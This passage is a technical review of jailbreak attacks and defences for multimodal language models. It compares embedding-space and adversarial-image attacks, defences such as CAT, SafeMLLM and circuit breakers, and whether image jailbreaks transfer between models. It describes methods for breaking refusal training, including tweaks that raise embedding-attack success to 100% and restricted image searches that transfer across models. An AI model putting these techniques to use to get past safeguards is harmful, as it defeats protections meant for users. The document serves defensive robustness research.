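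The distinction also affects forecasts of what an attacker can do. Zou and colleagues call free optimisation of input embeddings an unrealistically strong threat model for language models. It greatly exaggerates what an attacker can do by changing each pixel of a photograph by at most 8/255, since such changes may move the embeddings only slightly. The exaggeration is smaller for a user who can upload arbitrary static.

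### Robustness across norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that some kinds of robustness exclude each other, at least in a simple task. A defender who gets the budget wrong therefore can't assume that robustness to one kind of perturbation will extend to others. Their work was on image classifiers, before multimodal chat models existed.

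Suppose a classifier must distinguish two classes using one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is usually +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Each weak feature is very noisy and averages +0.02 or −0.02, but their sum averages +200 or −200. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.04 can reverse the average of every weak feature, but can change the strong one by at most 0.04. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 (the sum of the absolute changes) can reverse the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak ones by at most 2.

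A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the first attack but fails against the second, and one that relies on the weak features does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an average error rate below 50% over the two attacks, which is the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The conflicts were milder in real data. On handwritten digits and small photographs, training on several kinds of perturbation together usually added 5% to 10% to the error rate, compared with training a separate model for each attack. The digit model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks did much worse. Training had hidden the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks follow, so the model seemed to resist them, but its accuracy was 52% under attacks that don't use gradients.

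Comparable budgets are hard to choose even within pixel space. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares defences on small photographs of 3,072 colour values, with budgets of 4/255 in the L-infinity norm and 7.84 in the L1 norm. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L1 norm of about 48, six times the L1 budget. But the L1 budget allows an attacker to change seven values from their minimum to their maximum, and the L-infinity budget does not allow this for even one value. Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other excludes. The same will generally be true of a ball in embedding space and the set of embeddings an attacker can reach within a pixel budget.

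Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested transfer more broadly in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories, using L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations, distortions of the JPEG-compressed image, and elastic deformations that bend the picture. They then tested the classifiers against 32 attacks of these five types, at various sizes. Training on strong elastic deformations generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types.

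L2 training transferred better than L-infinity training, with slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against everything else. CAT and targeted LAT also use L2 budgets, but a norm that works well on pixels may not work well on embeddings, because the encoder has already stretched some directions and flattened others.

In later results on language models, robustness also failed to carry over from one attack to another. Zou and colleagues compared their circuit-breaker version of Mistral with one trained by R2D2. GCG, the attack used in R2D2 training, succeeded on 7.8% of requests to the R2D2 model and 11.2% of requests to the circuit-breaker model. When the attacker optimised input embeddings instead, the success rates were 46.3% and 15.7%. Their strongest model, a version of Llama 3 called Cygnet, gave harmful answers in only one of the ten test conditions,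 the embedding attack, which succeeded on 7.9% of requests.

In those comparisons, the defence faced a more flexible attack than the one used in training. It is harder to predict how an embedding-trained defence will perform against images, because images are more restricted than free embeddings in some respects and go far beyond CAT's budget in others. For such cases, Kang and colleagues advise testing a range of sizes for every type of attack. The smallest should barely affect a model trained against it, and the largest should do substantial damage or confuse a person looking at the image. They showed that badly matched ranges could make L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. Comparing one embedding budget with one pixel budget could mislead in the same way.

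## Tests of embedding-level defences against adversarial images

Based on distance alone, CAT should do almost nothing against adversarial images, because in LLaVA-1.5 its budget would have to be about 360 times as large to reach an average image embedding from a word embedding. Yin and colleagues tested it on images as a baseline for SafeMLLM. They took the language models out of six multimodal models, trained them with CAT on text alone, and reconnected each one to its image encoder and projector. They did the same with R2D2, which trains on token strings found by GCG.

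### Text-trained language models and unseen images

The main image attack was ImgJP, developed by Niu and colleagues. It uses PGD to optimise a single image until the model tends to begin compliant answers to 25 harmful requests, and it sets no limit on how much the image changes. Yin and colleagues gave the attacker the weights of each defended model and 100 optimisation steps. They then paired the finished image with 100 other requests, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the answers contained detailed harmful content. These are the attack success rates:

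| Model | Undefended | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 60% | 10% | 23% | 2% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 65% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 40% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| InstructBLIP (13B) | 85% | 42% | 24% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 75% | 61% | 9% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 59% | 27% | 4% | 0% |
| Average | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

CAT cut the average attack success rate by more than two thirds, although its training included no images. The largest reductions were on LLaVA-1.5, where ordinary image embeddings lie far outside CAT's perturbation budget. The resistance evidently extends well beyond the perturbations used in training, as the weak claim requires.

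The protection is uneven, though, and the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 still complied with half of the requests. GCG, a text attack, also had its highest success rate against that model, at 24%, so testing with it would have given some warning. Across the six CAT models, the success rates of GCG and ImgJP have a correlation of 0.78, but this drops to 0.18 when that model is excluded.

The number of image embeddings doesn't explain the differences between models. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 and InstructBLIP uses 32, but CAT did at least as well on LLaVA-1.5. The language model CAT starts from may matter more than how the image is fed into it, since LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna 1.5 and the others use Llama 2 or earlier versions of Vicuna.

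R2D2 halved the average success rate without any continuous perturbations, and it beat CAT on both MiniGPT-4 models. Some of the protection may therefore come from training refusals under attack, regardless of what the attack changes. The comparison also lacks a model trained on CAT's refusals without an attack. The closest is VLGuard, which fine-tunes a model on harmful images and questions paired with safe answers. This ordinary safety training barely helped on the two LLaVA models, even though it included images. ImgJP succeeded on average 62% of the time after VLGuard, compared with 67% before it and 6.5% after CAT.

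The picture changes somewhat with the attack. The Visual Adversarial Attack (VAA) optimises an image on its own, with no request beside it, to make the model produce 66 toxic texts. It takes 5,000 steps, and the test then pairs the image with 40 harmful instructions. VLGuard did much better here, with an average of 8.75% on the LLaVA models, compared with 48.75% undefended and 2.5% for CAT. The averages over all six models were:

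| Attack | Undefended | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (image) | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA (image) | 35.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GCG (text) | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN (text) | 81.2% | 41.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep (request printed in an image) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful phrase in an image) | 16.5% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

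CAT reduced the success of GCG by 84%, VAA by 87% and ImgJP by 69%. There is no consistent sign that its resistance carries over less well to images than to text.

A model that could no longer interpret images would also resist image attacks, so it matters whether reconnecting the parts did much damage. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 image questions, the average score of the six models fell from 28.1 to 27.1 with CAT and to 25.4 with R2D2. The 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 had the largest drop under CAT, from 21.8 to 18.7. The CAT models could evidently still use the encoder's output.

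### How SafeMLLM trains

SafeMLLM nearly eliminated the remaining successes. One round of its training goes like this:

1. The software draws four harmful requests from a set of 100. Each comes with a compliant opening *c* and a refusal *r*, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote in varied wording.
2. It places eight vectors before the request and eight after it, starting from the embeddings of random words.
3. With the model's weights fixed, it takes 40 gradient steps on the vectors to make *c* more likely. The same 16 vectors have to work for all four requests.
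4. With the vectors fixed, it updates the language model and projector to make *r* more likely. It also trains them on four harmless questions about images.

The researchers ran 250 rounds for each model, which took about four hours on one GPU. For a single request, the attack minimises

−log p(c) − λ · log σ(log p(c) − log p(r)),

where σ is the logistic function and λ is 0.1. The defence minimises the same expression with *c* and *r* exchanged. The second term is simpler than it looks, because

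σ(log p(c) − log p(r)) = p(c) / (p(c) + p(r)).

This term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If p(c) is 0.001 and p(r) is 0.004, the fraction is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 if both probabilities become a thousand times smaller. A model can therefore do well on this term while giving the refusal almost no probability. When Yin and colleagues trained with this term alone, the models often produced strings of word fragments.

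SafeMLLM's vectors may not move far in 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If each step follows only the sign of the gradient, as in the usual form of PGD, each number in a vector can change by at most 0.04. A vector of 4,096 numbers can then move by at most 2.6, while LLaVA-1.5's average image embedding has a length of 40. SafeMLLM, like CAT, may therefore have protected the model against images without training on anything close to an image embedding.

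To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and repeated the ImgJP attack on the 13-billion-parameter models:

| Removed from training | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vectors before the request | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Vectors after the request | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Terms in log p(c) and log p(r) alone | 8% | 20% | 0% |
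| Ratio terms | 23% | 18% | 0% |

Removing either set of vectors leaves eight, so the difference between those two rows comes from position. On InstructBLIP, training with vectors where the image goes was clearly better. But training with vectors only after the request, where these models never place an image, still cut ImgJP's success from 85% to 23% on InstructBLIP and from 65% to 5% on MiniGPT-4. The choice of loss mattered about as much as position on InstructBLIP, and more on MiniGPT-4. None of the changes had much effect on LLaVA-1.5, which the researchers attribute to the safety training already in Vicuna 1.5.

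On MiniGPT-4, they also tried 2, 8, 32 and 64 vectors on each side. More vectors helped at first, but the defence got worse at 64. They suggest that so many vectors make training harder. If so, a defender can't simply match LLaVA-1.5's 576 image embeddings and expect better protection.

The results on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench need another explanation, because SafeMLLM never trains a model to refuse harmless text paired with an image containing the harmful request. Some of the defended models may have become worse at reading the image. On MM-Vet's text-reading questions, the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP fell from 22.6 to 13.5 and the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 from 14.2 to 9.3. Worse reading can't explain the results for LLaVA-1.5, whose 7-billion-parameter version scored 24.0 before SafeMLLM training and 24.1 after, yet gave no harmful answers on FigStep or MM-SafetyBench.

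The models might also refuse too readily when asked to answer a question printed in an image. The harmless training questions guard against excessive refusal in general, and a model trained without them declined to say how many sinks were in a bathroom. But neither good answers about ordinary photographs nor FigStep's success rate shows how a model responds to a harmless printed question.

### Training on pixels instead

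If free vectors are a poor substitute for images, training on real adversarial images should give better protection. Yin and colleagues compared the two. In one version, they replaced the eight vectors before the request with an image, optimised its pixels, and kept the eight vectors after the request. In another, they perturbed the image and text positions at the input and at the four hidden layers that Sheshadri and colleagues used for LAT. The table gives the time for one training round and the success rate of ImgJP afterwards.

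| What the training attack changes | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 84 s, 5% | 264 s, 0% |
| Input embeddings and hidden states | 56 s, 10% | 192 s, 3% |
| Free vectors (SafeMLLM) | 21 s, 6% | 39 s, 0% |

Training on free vectors protected the models about as well as training on adversarial images, and took a quarter of the time on the smaller model and a seventh on the larger one. Most of the time saved comes from sending eight vectors through the language model instead of 576 at each step of the attack. This is the best evidence that a defender can train on embeddings instead of images.

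However, the comparison can't show that the methods are equally good. With 100 requests, 5% and 6% differ by one answer, and even the gap between 6% and 10% could easily be due to chance. All 100 requests also share one adversarial image, so an unlucky optimisation run would lower the whole score. An attack with more steps or several restarts might reveal differences between the methods that are hidden when nearly every attempt fails.

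Later work has made adversarial images part of training. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, aimed first at the projector, which SafeMLLM never trains to resist adversarial images. Their attack finds a change of at most 8/255 per colour value that moves the projected embeddings as far as possible, and the projector then learns to undo the movement. If *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one and F the function from image to projected embeddings, the projector's loss is

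‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂².

Further training combines adversarial images with GCG suffixes and also updates the language model. This training reduced the weighted average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak on LLaVA-1.5 from 45.2% to 5.4%. Replacing the encoder with one trained to resist adversarial images reduced the average only to 43.8%.

These figures can't show whether pixels are better than embeddings for training. The researchers tested with a fixed collection of text jailbreaks and images that show harmful content in words or pictures, and did not optimise new images against the defended models. The test therefore contained hardly any adversarial noise for a robust encoder to resist.

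In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) use synthetic vectors to address a different weakness, where the harmful part of a request appears only in the image. They start from the encoder's output for a blank image and adjust it until the frozen model describes it as showing a chosen harmful activity. They then replace the harmful words in the request with "this activity" and train the model to refuse the combination. In the break-in example, the vectors would represent the break-in and the text would only ask how to do what the image shows.

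SEA therefore covers harmless text beside a harmful image, which CAT and SafeMLLM leave out. Its vectors also pass through the projector, so the language model receives only what the projector can produce, even if no image leads to exactly those vectors. But the vectors represent harmful content and are not designed to defeat a refusal, so success with them would be little evidence of protection against adversarial noise beside an openly harmful request.

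Other studies train models on adversarial images to keep their answers accurate. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model from scratch on adversarial images, then used such images again when training the combined model to follow instructions. They report that robustness improved by about 30% for captions and 20% for questions about images. *AdPO* (2025) trains a model to prefer the kind of answer it gives for a clean image over the kind it gives for an adversarial one. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also evaluates captions and answers to questions. Such training doesn't teach a model to refuse, so one that describes the router correctly could still help with the break-in.

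### Circuit breakers on Chameleon

Rando and colleagues used adversarial images for Chameleon to test circuit breakers trained only on text. They trained two small networks, which they call tokenizer shortcuts, to get a gradient past the rounding step in Chameleon's image tokenizer.

The embedding shortcut maps each unrounded vector directly to an embedding of 4,096 numbers, which need not match a codebook entry. The one-hot shortcut assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary and gives the language model the average of their embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Either shortcut lets an attacker follow the gradient back to the pixels.

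The researchers optimised a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests, with no limit on the changes, and tested it with and without the shortcut:

| Shortcut used to optimise the image | Success with the shortcut in place | Success with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| One-hot | 71.3% | 47.5% |

The embedding shortcut's 70.0% did not predict the result for the same images, which was 0.0%. But the 0.0% understates what images can do, because the one-hot shortcut found working images for nearly half the requests.

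Even that result depended on the temperature setting. The one-hot network is usually almost certain of one entry, which leaves little gradient for the others, so the researchers used a temperature of 6 to spread out its probabilities. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the success rate was 12.9% with the shortcut and 0.0% with the real tokenizer. An attacker who tried only that temperature would have concluded that Chameleon was safe from such images.

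The researchers then applied circuit breakers trained only on text and optimised new images against the defended model. Attack success fell from 71.3% to 0.0% for one-hot images and from 70.0% to 3.8% for embedding-shortcut images. It fell from 63.8% to 10.0% for GCG, a text attack, so in this experiment a defence trained on text protected against images at least as well as against text.

A single image meant for every request did somewhat better. It was optimised through the embedding shortcut on 20 other requests, and it succeeded on 72.5% of the test requests without circuit breakers and on 10.0% with them. With only 80 test requests, 3.8% is three successes and 10.0% is eight, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

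The per-request tests of circuit breakers kept the shortcut in place, so the attacker controlled pixels but the language model received vectors outside its codebook instead of the tokens that the real tokenizer would have produced. This setup should favour the attacker, since both kinds of image worked better with the shortcut than without it on the original model. That makes the defence's success more convincing, although the study gives no matching figures for circuit breakers with the real tokenizer.

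Scoring is a bigger problem because circuit breakers often made Chameleon produce gibberish, which the automated judge sometimes counted as harmful. The researchers corrected for this by discounting any apparent attack success with more than 15 special characters, not counting common punctuation. They applied this rule only to the defended model, and it could also discard harmful answers containing program code. For one-hot images, the defended model refused 66.2% of the time, and none of its answers counted as harmful. The other third were neither, so the defence seems to work partly by making answers useless.

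Chameleon is also an unusually favourable case for transfer from text to images. Its developers trained it on text and image tokens together from the start, so a text-trained defence may transfer more easily than it would in an adapter-based model.

### Circuit breakers on LLaVA-NeXT

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on an adapter-based model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, using both text and images for training. To make the image examples, they had a LLaVA model describe ordinary photographs, then had a language model without safety training write harmful requests and answers related to the descriptions. Each example paired a photograph with a harmful request and answer, and none of the photographs were adversarial. Training alternated between text and image examples, and applied the rerouting loss at layer 16 to everything after the image embeddings. The encoder and projector stayed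 frozen.

The test used 133 harmful combinations of text and image. For each, PGD took 1,000 steps to find a change of at most 32/255 per colour value that made the model begin a compliant answer. The researchers labelled the answers by hand. For comparison, they tried a safety prompt that told the original model to refuse harmful questions.

| | Original model | With safety prompt | With circuit breakers |
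|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| PGD image attack | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |

Circuit breakers cut the model's compliance with harmful requests by 84% under attack. Much of that reduction would have been possible without any resistance to adversarial images, because the original model complied with most harmful requests even without an attack. The safety prompt, a useful control, also made the model refuse most requests, but adversarial images completely undid its effect. With circuit breakers, the same attack raised compliance only from three requests to 19.

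The attack still worked on 22.9% of requests involving illegal activities, but on none involving hate speech. Ordinary performance hardly changed. The model scored 34.2 instead of 34.7 on MMMU, a test of knowledge and reasoning with images.

This experiment supports the idea that a defence in the language model can resist adversarial images without changing the encoder. It provides less evidence about whether text training transfers to images. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train a second version without the image examples.

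### Embedding success as a forecast

In the original circuit-breaker results, embedding attacks appear to predict image attacks very well. Before circuit-breaker training, optimised embeddings succeeded on 92.1% of requests to Mistral, and adversarial images succeeded on 91.0% of requests to LLaVA-NeXT, which also uses a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After training, the success rates fell to 15.7% and 14.3%.

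The agreement did not survive a better embedding attack. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious of the low figures because an attack with no limit on the embeddings should normally succeed every time. They made three changes to it:

1. Each step followed the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. The original attack had been very sensitive to its learning rate.
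2. The vectors started from a sentence telling the model to follow instructions and answer in a toxic way. The original attack had started from a row of the letter "x", and the models tended to continue with more of the same after a compliant opening.
3. The software sampled an answer every five steps, 20 in all, and counted a request as broken if any of the answers was harmful.

With the first two changes, success rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. With all three, it reached 100% on both models. Schwinn and Geisler did no further tuning. They checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand. They found one false success among the positive decisions and three missed successes among 20 negative ones, so the judge probably didn't inflate the success rates.

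This is strong evidence that circuit breakers don't produce refusal for every possible embedding. But the vectors that broke the defence need not correspond to any image, so a defended model can fail on every request in this test and still resist images limited to within 32/255 of the original.

The number of tries also has a large effect on the measured success rate. If an image attack had a 14.3% chance of success on each of 20 independent tries, it would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Real tries on the same request aren't independent, and some requests are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a gap between 14.3% and 100% could come largely from the scoring rule rather than any difference between images and embeddings.

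The models also differed, as the text versions had circuit breakers at layers 10 and 20, while LLaVA-NeXT had them at layer 16 and had been trained on images. A firm comparison would run both attacks on one defended multimodal model, with the optimised vectors in the image positions and the same requests, judge and number of tries. Rando and colleagues came closest to this with Chameleon, where the embedding shortcut reached 70.0%, well above the result for any of their images passed through the real tokenizer.

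Another drawback of using an unlimited embedding attack as a forecast is that it can give every model the same score, which doesn't show which will do better against images. Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna 1.5 and an earlier Mistral, none of which had circuit breakers. By contrast, in Yin and colleagues' experiments, ImgJP scored 75% on the undefended 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 9% on the CAT version. To predict a difference like that, an embedding attack would need limits that keep it from always succeeding on every model.

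Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks an unrealistic threat to proprietary models but recommend them as a sanity check. If a defence appears to withstand unlimited embedding perturbations, the most likely explanation is that the attack was weak, and the researchers who ran it may have used an equally weak attack on images.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

The image attacks on these defences had access to the defended model's weights but mostly used the same objective as on any other model. That objective is a poor fit for circuit breakers because PGD optimises the image to produce a compliant opening, which the model can then follow with nonsense. An attacker who knew how the defence worked could instead optimise for a complete harmful answer, or for hidden states at layer 16 that resemble the original model's. The 14.3% for LLaVA-NeXT is therefore a lower bound on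 what image attacks can achieve.

Researchers often test jailbreak defences by running a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises this practice and reports breaking 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially, with strong attacks adapted to each one.

Attacks adapted to a defence aren't always stronger than unadapted ones, however. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares the two on eight defences against instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Adapted attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. In some of the others, text optimised on the undefended model worked better than text optimised on the defended one, perhaps because the defence made effective attacks harder to find without removing the weakness.

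The same could happen with images. With almost no extra computation, a tester could optimise an ImgJP image on the original LLaVA-1.5 and submit it to the CAT and SafeMLLM versions. If that image succeeded more often than one optimised on the defended model, the low success rates would partly reflect a failed search. Xhonneux and colleagues ruled out hidden gradients for two of their CAT models by breaking them with unconstrained embedding attacks, but a search over pixels also depends on gradients through the image encoder.

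All the multimodal models in these jailbreak tests are also old. LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP date from 2023, and Chameleon and LLaVA-NeXT from 2024. Unlike Qwen3-VL, none of them feeds image features directly into several layers of the language model, so the results may not hold for newer designs.

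## Whether image attacks transfer between models as embedding attacks do

Besides testing defended models, researchers can find out how closely adversarial images resemble embedding perturbations by developing an attack on one model and trying it on another. Vectors optimised in one model's embedding space usually fail in another's, whereas text attacks often work on other models. If images act on a language model as embedding perturbations do, an image that breaks one model should fail on most others.

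Whether image attacks transfer also matters to a customer of a commercial service, who may have to optimise the router photograph on an open model and hope that it works on the service's model.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that transfer depends on where the attacker intervenes. A data-space attack changes an input that every model receives, such as the text of a prompt. A representation-space attack changes the vectors inside a particular model. They expect data-space attacks to transfer, and representation-space attacks to transfer only if the two models arrange their vectors similarly. They compare image attacks on adapter-based models to representation-space attacks, although the attacker changes only pixels.

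### One function in two sets of coordinates

The argument starts with a network that turns an input *x* into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed vector of weights. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

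A changed input x + δ therefore has exactly the same effect on both. If the attacker adds δ to the representation instead, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ).

The attack does equal damage only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. This holds for every δ only if Qᵀw = w.

For example, let φ(x) = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), so the output is 3. If Q is a quarter turn anticlockwise, the second network has the representation (4, −3) and the weights (0, −1), and its output is also 3. Adding (1, 0) to each representation raises the first network's output to 4 but leaves the second's at 3.

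Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection and give the attacker the best δ within an L2 budget, which points along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first. It equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is

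E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH)).

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the embedding length H is 4,096 and the average ratio is 1.2%. The average is inversely proportional to the square root of H, so a representation four times as long halves it. Only the chance of a large ratio falls exponentially, although a heading in the paper describes the average as falling that way. At H = 4,096, the paper's bound puts the chance of a ratio of 10% or more, in either direction, below three in a billion.

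Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. A bigger problem for applying the derivation to images is that pixels are an input, so a changed photograph would count as x + δ and transfer perfectly, however much the vectors inside the two networks differed. The derivation can explain why optimised vectors fail on a new model, but not why images do. That requires the further assumption that multimodal models compute different functions of the pixels, at least for adversarial pictures, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

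### Experiments on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training. They took 20 pictures of one class from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and optimised a single perturbation to make a classifier assign them to another class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Hidden-layer perturbations worked on the attacked classifiers but rarely on others, although those at the earliest layer sometimes partly transferred. Optimising against up to seven classifiers at once made no clear difference.

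The pixel perturbations may have been very large, though, with L-infinity budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget was about eight times the common 8/255, and the largest would have let the attacker replace the whole image. In that case, some of the transfer could come from perturbations that look like the target class.

For language models, the researchers optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors and placed them before harmful requests. A soft prompt can only be used on models with the same embedding length, so they grouped eight models into three sets by length and tested soft prompts on other models in the same set. Nearly all failed. The optimisation was unstable, and success on the attacked model varied widely between random seeds, but even the soft prompts that worked well on that model failed on the others.

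The same attack did transfer among the original 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 12 checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets for up to 800 steps. Many soft prompts succeeded as often on another version as on the one they were made to attack. When two of these versions processed the same text, their hidden states had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

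A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among 100 texts in one model with those in another, so rotating all of one model's vectors doesn't change the score. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, but some pairs of independent models also scored as high as 0.99. Like the two networks in the derivation, these pairs have the texts in nearly the same arrangement but in different coordinates. A high CKA score is therefore weak evidence that a soft prompt will transfer.

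The fine-tuned versions also behave almost identically, so this experiment can't show whether attacks transfer because the vectors are aligned or because the models are nearly the same. The result does fit the derivation, which predicts transfer when Q is close to the identity matrix.

### Image jailbreaks that fail on other models

Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain a failure reported in an earlier study with some of the same researchers, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). In it, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 open models, most of them from Prismatic, a family of adapter-based models that combine different encoders, language models and training data. Each attack optimised one image to work with many harmful requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial language model, scored the answers for how harmful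 and useful they were.

Every attack broke the model or models it targeted. An attack on a single model took fewer than 500 gradient steps. Transfer depended on how closely related the models were:

| Image optimised on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Other models, some with the same encoder or language model | Little or no transfer |
| Eight varied models | Models outside the eight | Little or no transfer |
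| One model | Models with the same starting weights and extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model |
| A model trained for one epoch | The same model after three epochs | About 40%, compared with 30% without an attack |
| A model with one-stage training | The same design with two-stage training | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives | A ninth relative | Close to the maximum, except on the two-stage model |

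In two-stage training, developers first train the projector alone, then train it together with the language model. One-stage training skips the first step. The two models started from identical weights, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that how image features enter the language model is critical to transfer. Rando and colleagues also found no transfer between Chameleon models, which have no such projector, so the projector can't be the only obstacle.

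Images optimised for a simpler goal have also transferred poorly. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make a model answer "unknown" to any question. The images almost never worked on models with a very different design. They succeeded about 10% of the time between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which share an encoder but use different language models.

Text attacks transferred better than image attacks between the Prismatic models. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimise a suffix on two of these models at a time, then tried it on 14 others with no image in the input. The success rate of a single suffix could range from 0% to 100% across those models. It tended to be higher on models built on the same language model as the attacked pair, while a shared encoder made little difference. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, sharing a language model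 did not help image attacks transfer.

To find out why image attacks didn't transfer, Gupta and colleagues bypassed the encoder and projector by optimising a perturbation directly on an image's embeddings after the projector. This attack did transfer. They also compared the models' vectors for 100 ordinary pictures. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors, but in the final layer, models that shared a language model had highly similar ones. They conclude that the projector prevents image attacks from transferring.

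This result complicates the comparison between images and embedding perturbations, because in these models perturbations of the image embeddings transferred and perturbations of the pixels did not. The two kinds of attack may depend on different details of a model. Soft prompts can fail on an unrelated language model because that model uses its vectors differently. An image can fail even when the language model is the same, because a different projector turns it into different vectors.

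Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that images give the attacker too much freedom. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible 512 by 512 images, compared with roughly 10^100 possible suffixes in a typical GCG attack. With so many images available, the search may settle on a pattern that exploits peculiarities of the attacked model. This would also explain why breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one. If the explanation is right, restricting the search should help images transfer even between models with different projectors.

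### Image jailbreaks that transfer

A claim of transfer needs a baseline, because the second model may comply without the attack. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported that images from their ImgJP attack transferred to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues question this result because the study counted any answer that lacked a refusal phrase as a success and did not report success rates without the attack. When they sent LLaVA the request from one of the study's examples of successful transfer, but with no image, the model wrote an almost identical answer.

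Other reports of transfer are harder to dismiss. Gupta and colleagues list several, including one by Hu and colleagues from 2025, and describe how these attacks differ from the ones that failed to transfer. Some put meaningful content in the image, and some sought toxic output in general instead of answers to harmful requests. Others, including the attack by Hu and colleagues, were targeted, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that worked for every request. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which difference matters most.

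Newer results make it unlikely that the demand for a universal image is what prevents transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised one image for many requests on a single model, Qwen2-VL, and it worked on several others. They restricted the search to smooth patterns that still work when moved, rotated or resized, and rewarded answers for their meaning rather than their exact words. They also changed the wording of the requests, so the right baseline is the new wording with no image. These are the attack success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

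| Attack | Qwen2-VL (attacked) | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GLM-4.1V | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, no image | 10.2% | 10.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 91.2% |
| Image from an unrestricted search | 63.3% | 27.7% | 2.3% | 9.4% | 80.0% |
| Image from a restricted search | 72.7% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 92.9% |

LLaVA-1.6 complied with most requests even without an image, so its results provide little evidence about transfer. Across the other three target models, the success rate averaged 4% with the wording alone, 13% with the unrestricted image and 46% with the restricted one. The restrictions made much less difference on the attacked model. This pattern is expected if unrestricted images fail to transfer because the search exploits peculiarities of one model.

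The restricted images also developed shapes that resemble writing. Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes act as shared cues, because many models learn to read text in pictures. If so, the attack depends on something that different encoders recognise, which makes it more like a data-space attack. Gupta and colleagues' explanation may still hold for images from an unrestricted search, but it can't account for every adversarial image given to an adapter-based model.

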